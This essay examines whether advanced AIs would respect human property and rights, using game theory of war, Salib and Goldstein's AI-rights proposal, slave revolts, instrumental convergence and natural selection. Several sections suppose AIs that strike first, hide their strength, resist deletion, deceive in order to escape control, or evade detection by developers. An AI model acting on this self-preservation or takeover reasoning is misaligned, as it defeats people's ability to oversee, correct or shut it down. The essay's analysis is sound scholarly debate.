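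The two dangers can still affect each other. Alexander argues that law-abiding AIs would preserve existing property, but that depends on the law staying the same. A government that no longer needed its citizens could change the laws on pensions, shares or voting, and law-abiding AIs would then enforce the new laws. AIs that obeyed only the ruler would be worse, because the ruler would no longer risk soldiers refusing an order. Developers could try to keep that check by training AIs to refuse unconstitutional orders. People would then depend on the AIs to judge when to disobey, so it would again matter whether AIs could be trusted with power.

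## Wars between states and revolts of slaves

In the nineteenth century, governments gave the vote to people they feared. Some writers want humans to give AIs legal rights for a similar reason. They argue that an AI has little to lose by attacking first if its owner may delete it at any time. Their argument starts from a theory of why states go to war, and the history of slavery is an obvious test of it.

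### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing on roughly what a war would have decided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose side A would win a war with probability 0.7, the prize is worth 1, and fighting destroys 0.1 of value for each side. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than fighting. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

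Private information can prevent the deal. If B thought A had only a 0.4 chance of winning, B would offer at most 0.5 and A would refuse. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses, but Fearon points out that it could not use this to get a better offer, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

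The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which also made the vote more convincing to the poor than a promise of money. Powell (2006) argues that even disputes that seem to allow no compromise, such as who will sit on a throne, are commitment problems. Rival claimants could draw lots if each trusted the other to accept the result.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

Commitment problems are worst when one side is getting stronger. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.7 to 0.1 next period and stay there. A's discount factor is 0.9, so a steady income of 1 a period is worth 10 today. War settles the dispute for good, and its damage reduces each side's income by 0.1 every period. If A fights now, it gets an average of 0.6 a period, worth 6 today.

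If A keeps the peace, B can give A everything this period, which is worth 1. From next period, B would fight rather than let A have more than 0.2 a period, because war would then be worth 0.8 a period to B. A's later income is therefore worth at most 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8 today. Peace is worth at most 2.8 to A in total, so A attacks.

B also loses from war, which leaves it with 2. A permanent split of 0.65 to 0.35 would be worth 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B. B would gladly promise that split today, but A knows that B will demand more once it is stronger. Fearon counts the losses from war only once, which makes attacking look even better for A, because war is then worth 6.9 to A and peace at most about 2.

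A need not fear that B will ever attack. It fights because of the peace terms it would have to accept later.

Whether A does better to fight now or wait depends on how fast its chance of winning falls. If that chance fell by only 0.04 a period, A could take everything this period and still be able to fight a war worth 5.6 next period. Waiting would then be worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04, slightly more than fighting now.

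Historians often explain the First World War as a preventive war. Russia's army was growing, and German leaders feared what Russia would soon be able to demand in the Balkans at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

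Others dispute this. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted the war for aims of its own. Jack Levy thinks fear of decline is rarely enough by itself to cause a war. Fearon agrees about 1914, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to take the risk.

Humans facing AIs that grow stronger would be in A's position. They might shut the AIs down while they still could, and AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first or hide their strength. An AI could sincerely promise to treat people well later, but people would have no way to enforce the promise. By the arithmetic above, waiting would be much less risky for people during a slow takeoff than during a fast one.

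Unlike Germany, which could not stop Russia from growing, humans decide whether to build stronger AIs, though competition between countries may make it hard to stop. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to that competition and finds a significant risk that states will fight before one of them develops superintelligence.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

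*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026) considers AIs that are partly misaligned, can plan against an opponent, and are strong enough that a war with them could go either way. The law today treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner will want to replace a partly misaligned AI with one that does more of what the owner wants, and the police and courts would side with the owner. The AI would then achieve none of its goals.

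Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

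Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect deletion. A right not to be deleted might help a little. If humans kept the AIs working for them but treated them well enough that the AIs got 1,500 and humans got 3,500, the AIs would obey, since fighting would bring them only 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to satisfy the AIs, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would expect humans to withdraw any right that required them to give up so much.

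Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a sale, but it could not enforce a treaty against destroying each other, because the winner would have no court to fear. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged or threatened it. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

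These rights do not make peace certain, because a side that expects an attack would still do better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, while doing so is a visible sacrifice, to show AIs that humans mean to cooperate. They would not let AIs freely copy or improve themselves, or keep their activities private.

### How much trade peace would need

Fearon is more pessimistic about repeated dealings. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot keep the peace between them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein in effect answer that each gunslinger should be worth more to the other alive, which depends on the size of the gains from trade.

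The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but this is wrong if the discount is large enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough.

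If the two sides trade once a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing next year about 80 percent as much as this year. A patient AI could easily do that. But the discount must also account for the chance that trade will end. On these payoffs, an AI that saw a one in four chance each year that humans would run out of things to sell would do better to attack now than to rely on trading forever.

Salib and Goldstein also think that trade can remove the pressure to strike before a rival grows. They call this pressure the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed a war on Sparta's alarm at the rise of Athens. In the earlier example, removing it takes a lot of trade. Suppose humans are side A and peaceful trade adds *g* a period to each side. If the AIs later take the whole disputed prize and humans keep only their gains from trade, peace is worth 1 + 10*g* to humans. Fighting is worth 6, so *g*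 must be 0.5, or half of everything in dispute, for peace to match it. If the AIs later concede as much as they would to avoid a fight, a *g* of about 0.17 is enough.

### What slaves had to lose

In 73 BC about seventy gladiators broke out of a training school at Capua in southern Italy. Tens of thousands of runaways joined their leader, Spartacus, and the rebels beat several Roman armies before Marcus Crassus destroyed them in 71 BC. Crassus crucified about 6,000 captives along the road from Capua to Rome. Many gladiators could expect to die in the arena anyway, so their revolt fits the idea that people without rights have nothing to lose by rebelling.

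But this was the last of Rome's three great slave wars, even though Romans kept slaves for centuries afterwards. Terror was one reason there were no more, and another was that owners often let slaves build up savings and sometimes let them buy their freedom. The savings legally belonged to the owner, but a slave who hoped to use them had something to lose by rebelling. Household slaves generally had better prospects of freedom than farm slaves and herdsmen, who supplied most of the recruits for the great revolts. This gives Salib and Goldstein some support, although farm slaves and herdsmen were also harder to watch.

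The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had nearly half a million slaves in 1791 and perhaps 30,000 whites. Slaves on the sugar plantations died so quickly that their owners kept importing replacements. In August 1791 the slaves revolted, and within months they had burned hundreds of plantations. They had little to lose for decades before the revolt, but by 1791 they also had a better chance of winning because the French Revolution had set the colony's free inhabitants against one another.

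The years that followed are better evidence for AI rights. French officials in the colony, who were short of soldiers against Spain and Britain, abolished slavery there in 1793, and Paris confirmed the decision in 1794. Toussaint Louverture, the ablest rebel commander, left the Spanish side and fought for France. Napoleon sent an army, which landed in 1802, and news arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. The former slaves had been loyal to France because it had freed them, but when they no longer expected to stay free, they went back to war and won their independence in 1804.

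The same colony counts against the idea that private rights are enough to prevent revolt. Its free people of colour, who were about as numerous as its whites, could own land, make contracts and go to court, and some were rich planters who owned slaves. Vincent Ogé, a wealthy member of this group, led an armed revolt in 1790 to demand political equality. Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about whether AIs should vote, but they note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property without the vote. An AI might not object to political exclusion as Ogé did, unless a government it could not influence started taxing away its earnings.

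### Emancipation and revenge

Defenders of slavery often predicted that ending it would lead to a massacre. Thomas Jefferson, who thought slavery was wrong, still expected that if freed slaves stayed in the country, one race would probably exterminate the other. Britain freed about 800,000 people in its colonies in the 1830s, the United States about four million in the 1860s, and Brazil roughly 700,000 in 1888. The freed people did not massacre their former owners in any of these cases. In the American South, most of the organised violence afterwards came from whites who wanted to regain control.

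These cases refute the claim that people who gain rights will use them to take revenge. They are weaker evidence about AIs, because the former owners' side kept the army, the courts and most of the land. Freed people who wanted revenge would have had little chance of getting it. But AIs with rights might soon be stronger than the humans who had granted those rights.

In Haiti the former slaves became the stronger side, and their first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had several thousand of the remaining French colonists killed in 1804. But this followed thirteen years of war and a French attempt to restore slavery. There is no large emancipation in which owners freed their slaves peacefully and the freed slaves then became far more powerful than their former owners.

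Legal rights did not always give people much protection either. Former slaves in Jamaica could own land and sue, but planters sat as magistrates. In 1865 a crowd with grievances about land and the courts attacked the courthouse at Morant Bay and killed about twenty people. Troops killed more than 400 in response. A right to sue would likewise protect an AI only if human judges were willing to rule against humans.

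### Corporations with armies

Salib and Goldstein observe that corporations, though not human, already have the legal rights they propose for AIs. Corporations can make contracts, own property and sue. They pursue goals that the people around them do not share, yet they mostly trade instead of fighting. But corporations act through people, who can refuse an order or go to prison for obeying it, and an AI would not need such people.

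Corporations have not always stayed peaceful. The English East India Company received its charter in 1600 and traded profitably in India for about a century and a half. It turned to conquest once the Mughal empire had weakened and conquest had become more profitable than trade. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal, and by 1765 it had the right to collect the province's taxes. In the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indians.

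Salib and Goldstein could reply that the law should never let an AI raise an army. They want to forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and to make them disclose how they use their computing power. Once AIs own property, courts can fine them, with larger fines for offences that would do more to help the AI escape human control. This is a good answer as long as courts are stronger than AIs. The Mughal empire also tried to set terms for the company's trade, but became too weak to enforce them.

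### The trading partners of 1914

Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review as evidence that trade keeps the peace. In that review, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The First World War is the famous exception. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. One war cannot refute a general tendency, but this one is worrying for the argument because Germany feared that a trading partner was about to become much stronger. Trade restrains a country only if that country expects the trade to continue on acceptable terms.

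The most encouraging evidence comes from India. Saumitra Jha found that towns that had been medieval ports, where Hindus and Muslims traded, had far fewer riots between 1850 and 1950 than other towns. Europeans had broken the Muslim merchants' dominance of overseas trade about two centuries earlier. So tolerance can apparently outlast the economic need that produced it. But Hindus had needed Muslim merchants for centuries and could not easily copy their advantages in shipping. AIs could probably learn much faster to do most of what humans do for them.

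### If humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the long run if human labour becomes worthless. AIs might trade for human land and minerals at first, but the trade would end once they had bought what they wanted. Assadi's version, in which AIs respect property because they fear one another, does not depend on human labour having value.

Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, think that comparative advantage could keep people in work after AIs surpassed them at everything, but they add that this depends on what the AIs are short of. If an AI with the goal of finding prime numbers is short of computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers, since people can live without advanced chips. If it is short of energy instead, people compete with it for that energy, and it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans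 starve.

They hope that greater ability would make this less likely, because a very capable AI could build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage. But it might then build more chips until energy ran short again. They also suggest that humans could prepare to cripple chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt the AIs much more than the humans. This would give an AI a reason not to attack even if it had no use for human workers, but only if it could not disable these preparations first.

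In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib also conceded to Filan that the prisoner's dilemma no longer describes an AI's choice if the AI is strong enough to win with little risk or loss.

### Whether rights would cost humans control

An AI that can earn money can buy computing power, and may become harder to control. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, war is practically certain if AIs of roughly human strength have no rights, so granting rights can only prevent the war or delay it. They accept that a delay could be disastrous if an AI used it to grow from a dangerous opponent into an unbeatable one.

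This reply assumes that people could not control such AIs by other means. If better monitoring or alignment could prevent conflict for ten years, rights that let AIs grow richer in that time might make people less safe.

A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Finland kept its independence after the war that followed, but lost more territory than Stalin had first demanded. Giving an AI computing power is the same kind of concession, since it makes the AI stronger.

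### Barnett's case for freedom

Barnett, who presents a peaceful loss of human influence as acceptable, also wants AIs to have legal freedoms. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) contrasts this approach with "AI control", research on keeping misaligned AIs from escaping or subverting safety measures. An AI that faces deletion if it reveals an unwanted goal will try to hide it. If the AI could pursue that goal openly and legally, it would have less reason to deceive anyone.

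This is an advantage over a policy of control alone. Deception would leave humans uncertain about what AIs wanted, and Fearon's theory implies that such uncertainty can lead to war. Even with legal freedom, an AI could get better terms by misrepresenting its strength, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a general right to privacy.

Barnett also expects independent, partly misaligned AIs to arrive before any AI could take over the world by force. If so, granting freedom early would be fairly safe at first and would give both sides time to learn to deal with each other. It is harder to predict what would happen as the AIs improved. Humans might want to take the freedoms back and, judging by Saint-Domingue, trying to do so would be especially dangerous.

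Part of Barnett's case is moral and does not depend on safety. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett, 2025) separates protecting AIs from harm, as the law protects children, from giving them legal autonomy. If AIs have a moral claim to autonomy, humans might owe them freedom even at some risk to themselves, just as slavery was wrong whether or not emancipation was safe for slaveowners.

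### Servants who do not mind

Slaves wanted freedom before anyone offered it, and their owners could not train them to stop wanting it. Developers might be able to create AIs that are content to serve, but some philosophers object on moral grounds. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that making willing servants would impair their autonomy. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* about AIs that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators.

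However, an AI might resist its owner without resenting servitude. Instrumental convergence would give even an AI that seeks prime numbers a reason to avoid being switched off, and it could value the right to buy computing time without having a human-like drive for freedom. But an AI that wanted only to serve its owner would not rebel to gain rights, and if it had them, it would presumably use them for its owner.

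## Human evolution and the origins of power and property

The historical cases so far all involve humans, whose behaviour may have causes that AIs would not share. People descend from primates that competed for mates and rank, and they grow up in societies that teach them what to want and what belongs to whom. They also face situations, such as having a weak and wealthy neighbour, that would matter to almost any agent with goals. Only these situational causes carry over to every AI. If conquest and ownership come from biology or upbringing, the precedents apply only to AIs that acquire the same traits in some other way.

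### An urge that evolved in primates

People have exterminated or domesticated less intelligent animals, and advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker denies that a smarter AI would therefore do the same to us. He thinks this inference confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. In humans it comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive.

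The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article. They say that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

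Male and female elephants are presumably about equally clever, so the comparison between them is good evidence that an intelligent animal can lack the urge to dominate. But an agent without that urge might still do great harm. The farmers who occupied Tasmania wanted grazing land, and the Aboriginal people would have lost that land whether or not the farmers enjoyed having power over them.

### Power as a means

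The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power and survival help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). An AI would not need an evolved fear of death to reach this conclusion.

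*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. A misaligned AI need not be like a bank robber either, since an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned.

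Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis mathematically in 2021. Roughly, they proved that most possible goals favour actions that keep more options open, and being switched off leaves an agent with none. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and its preferences among them are random. It will prefer one of the other nine 90 percent of the time.

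Thorstad objects that this kind of counting would also support implausible conclusions. Engineers could replace the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had 91 states and there were nine others, an agent with random preferences would choose Dreamland 91 percent of the time. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on a shuffled version of them.

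*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker version of the thesis. In its model, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose it as the other. But real positions are rarely so easy to rank. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to 25 percent, with the other nine at about 8 percent each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives a 25 percent chance of that outcome rather than 11 percent.

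This problem largely disappears if an AI can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it likes. Tarsney argues that almost any goal-directed agent would be tempted to seek such power, unless it expected to do very well anyway or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. He thinks the thesis may predict little in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. This is another reason to worry about a fast takeoff, which might give one AI a chance at absolute power that no conqueror has ever had. But Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and developers will try to make sure that they don't.

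### Motives learned from human writing

Zador and LeCun's argument relies on AIs not having evolved by natural selection, but language models learn from text written by people, who did. A model that learns to predict what ambitious, jealous or frightened people write might act on similar motives when given a task, even though it did not evolve them.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that such a model only mimics these motives. In biology, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth doesn't understand the deceptive markings on its wings, but its genes spread if the markings work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no comparable stake in whether it fools anyone. He also distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and belong to a self that wants to survive, from those of programs, which are narrow and depend on context.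 A language model, for example, does nothing until someone prompts it.

Boudry concedes that mimicry can be worrying. Someone robbed by an AI that is imitating a robber has still lost their property. His distinction matters more for how long a motive would last. Cortés pursued one aim for more than two years, despite a terrible defeat, whereas an imitated ambition might disappear when the task changed. One of Boudry's readers answers that the length of time over which AI agents pursue goals is doubling roughly every seven months, and expects coherent long-term goals to follow soon.

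AI models also learn about human morality from human writing, along with human ambition. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model had learned about human morality, but a response to an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a model would do with real power.

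If AIs do absorb human motives, human history becomes a better guide to their behaviour, both when they keep their contracts and when they behave like Pizarro. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, argues instead that much of the speculation about AI wrongly assumes that AIs will behave like people, because human goals evolved and AIs are engineered. Which view is right probably depends on how much of what a model learns from human text survives its later training.

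### Breeding selfish machines

AIs might also become selfish through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AIs would meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Companies will use many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful.

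Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has more options, so it tends to outperform the first and spreads. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI to spread at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. Similarly, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which accounts for about a quarter of cub deaths. They do this without malice, but lions that do it have more offspring.

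Suppose that 1 percent of AIs follow the looser rule and that companies make 10 percent more copies of them in each generation. They would make up half of all AIs after about 48 generations. That many human generations would take more than a thousand years, but AI generations could be months long or much shorter.

The main objection, made by Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that Lewontin's conditions also apply to dogs. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing those that attacked people or keeping them from reproducing. The traits that selection favors depend on who controls reproduction, and humans still decide which AIs to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AIs would be safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AIs.

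In the example above, if developers found and deleted a tenth of the rule-breaking AIs in each generation, the looser rule would slowly die out, because 1.1 × 0.9 is slightly less than 1. If they found and deleted only one in twenty, the looser rule would still take over, but in about 104 generations instead of 48. The outcome therefore depends largely on how well developers can detect bad behaviour and whether they want to remove it. A customer has good reason to reject an AI that cheats him, but less reason to reject one that makes him money by cheating someone else. Hendrycks makes a similar comparison with successful companies that pollute.

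The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels share some of Hendrycks's concern. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding could go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

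But dogs could not work out what the breeder was looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI might do this, but reply that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. Their objection is fair if natural selection is meant to be the original source of selfishness. It is less reassuring if the selfishness comes from instrumental reasoning or human text, since selection could then favour the AIs that were best at hiding it.

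Both sides think it would be very dangerous if AIs escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing power. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Quillette points out that such a release might be hard to undo, since after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. AIs that evolved this way could acquire something like the drives that Pinker attributes to primates, and human history would then be a better guide to their behavior.

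### Sharing meat and keeping possessions

Assadi argues that property owes more to the logic of coordination than to innate human values. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherers as practising "socially enforced altruism". A successful hunter more or less had to give his kill to the group. Other members ridiculed or shunned hunters who were not generous enough, and sometimes ambushed and killed them. Assadi adds that no group living roughly as our ancestors did accepts as much inequality as large modern societies. If strong property rights are recent, AIs would not need a human instinct to respect them.

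In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm argued that humans inherited both a tendency to dominate others and a dislike of being dominated, and that hunter-gatherers stayed equal by joining forces against anyone who tried to rule them. Many of the killings he discussed were of bullies and murderers. This complicates Pinker's account, because it suggests that people with a strong urge to dominate can fail when others can gang up on them. A few hunters with spears can kill the strongest man in the band while he sleeps. Humans may have no equivalent way of restraining a superintelligence, though other AIs might.

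Groups that enforce sharing can still have property. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, an animal traditionally belongs to the owner of the arrow that killed it, who has to share out the meat. People also have their own tools and ornaments. So Boehm's evidence suggests mainly that a group can refuse to let anyone keep a large surplus. That supports Assadi's claim that strong property rights are a convention, but it should worry rentiers, because their wealth is the kind that these groups made people give up.

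Some animals respect possession without any law. In the 1970s the biologist Nicholas Davies watched male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The male already in the patch won nearly every time, after a brief spiralling flight. When Davies got two males to settle in the same patch, so that each behaved as the owner, their contests lasted much longer. Later researchers suggested that owners may win partly because the sun has warmed them, which would make their wins less a matter of convention. Hans Kummer and colleagues found that a male hamadryas baboon who had seen another male with a female usually did not challenge him, and that the same two males reversed their behaviour when they swapped roles.

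Children start to defend other people's property early. In a 2011 experiment by Federico Rossano and colleagues, three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to take or throw away someone else's belongings, while two-year-olds protested mostly about their own. Three-year-olds have heard many adults tell them not to grab, so this doesn't show that concern for other people's property is innate.

In 2020 Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues tested whether children and captive great apes would leave a partner's food alone when the partner could not immediately reach it. The children mostly did, while the apes often took it all. Respect for what another animal is holding therefore seems widespread in nature, but respect for an absent owner's claim may be much rarer. Shares and land titles depend on this rarer kind of respect, because their owners are almost never there to defend them.

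### Why equals defer to owners

Butterflies have no courts or sense of fairness, but the biologist John Maynard Smith's hawk-dove-bourgeois game offers one explanation of their behaviour. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2, and one of them already has it. A "hawk" always fights. A "dove" never does, so it retreats from a hawk and splits the prize with another dove. A "bourgeois" acts like a hawk if it is the owner and like a dove if it is the intruder. The loser of a fight is injured, which lowers its payoff by 4.

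Between equals, a fight is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1 on average. Each animal is the owner half the time. The table gives the average payoff to the animal in the row.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In a population where everyone defers to owners, each animal gets a payoff of 1, while a hawk or a dove among them would get only 0.5. The convention is therefore stable without affection, police or an instinct for fairness. This is the best evidence that something like property can arise from the situation agents face when they live among others, and it would apply to AIs as much as to butterflies.

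The opposite convention, in which owners always give way to intruders, is equally stable in this game. A Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, seems to follow it. When one of these spiders loses its hiding place and enters another spider's, the resident usually leaves. So the game explains why agents might settle on some rule, but not why they would settle on the one that protects current owners. For instance, AIs could follow a rule that protected only one another's property.

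The convention also depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. If the intruder wins 95 percent of fights, attacking is worth

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7,

and retreating is worth 0. Fighting back would cost the owner 3.7 on average, so the owner should give up the prize without a fight. With these payoffs, an intruder gains from attacking whenever its chance of winning is above two-thirds. To deter one that wins 95 percent of the time, losing would have to cost it 38, or nineteen times the value of the prize.

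Assadi could object that the game leaves out the other AIs, which would fear being robbed next. In this example, their reaction would have to reduce the robber's payoff by more than 1.7, or 85 percent of the value of what it stole, to make the theft unprofitable. That is possible, but the game gives no reason to expect it. The game supports property among AIs of similar strength much better than it supports human property in a world of superintelligences.

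### Shared learning

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate other species mainly because they learn from one another, not because each person is so clever. Useful knowledge accumulates over generations until no individual could have worked it out alone. European explorers starved in places where local people, who were no cleverer, lived comfortably. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows until other Inuit arrived about forty years later and taught them.

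Henrich illustrates the point with two imaginary groups. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of inventing a certain tool in a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but has ten friends. Anyone who doesn't invent the tool has a 50 percent chance of learning it from each friend who knows it. If *p* is the share of people who end up with the tool, then

Geniuses: *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*

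Butterflies: *p* = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5*p*)¹⁰

Only 18 percent of Geniuses have the tool in the long run, compared with 99.9 percent of Butterflies.

AIs could be much better connected than the Butterflies. A skill that one copy learns can be copied directly to the others, without the loss that comes from teaching. In a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". Evolving AIs could inherit what earlier ones had learned, which animals cannot do through their genes, and could improve by design rather than by chance mutation. If Henrich is right, a large society of moderately clever AIs might be more powerful than one brilliant AI, and tests of a single model could underestimate what many could do together.

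Henrich's view also suggests limits on what a lone AI could do. It would begin with most of what people have written down, but running a chip factory takes practical knowledge that its workers may never have recorded. Pinker likewise argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which takes time however fast one thinks. People could also learn from AIs if the AIs explained their discoveries and people could understand them, but they might not have enough time. The Aztecs quickly learned to fight horsemen but never had time to learn to make gunpowder.

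Direct copying also weakens the argument from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that when developers share improvements between unrelated AIs, their lines of descent mix and natural selection "loses traction". An honest AI could adopt a cheating rival's best technique without becoming dishonest. So copying, the ability that would most strengthen AIs as a group, might also make them somewhat less likely to evolve ruthlessness.

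### Dodos, mice and ants

Human dominance may have come from shared learning, and its clearest example is how humans have treated other animals. Boudry and Friederich estimate that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of all mammals by weight. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this relationship as a precedent for AI, noting in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* that nobody respected the dodo's property rights. Sailors reached the dodo's home, Mauritius, around 1600, and it was extinct within about a century. They hunted it, but the rats, pigs and monkeys that came on their ships probably did more of the damage, so its extinction didn't require anyone to intend it.

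Yudkowsky and Soares say the few laws that protect animals reflect what people happen to care about. They expect AIs to think so fast that humans would look like statues to them, and they expect humans to have too little to offer for AIs to include them in a treaty. To make a similar point, they imagine a city that legally belongs to its mice, where they expect the human residents to end up with the power.

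This prediction is convincing for mice, but some helpless owners keep their property. A baby can inherit a house, and trustees will look after it for years. Adults protect the baby's house because they care about babies, were once babies themselves, and may have children of their own. Almost nobody cares about mice in this way. So the comparison partly assumes that AIs will not care about people, but alignment is meant to determine whether they will.

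Grace (2023) questions another animal comparison, the claim that AIs won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. For about $5, they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, and people can't force them to do it. In her view, which Assadi adopts, the only obstacle to this trade is that we can't talk to ants, whereas AIs will be able to talk to us.

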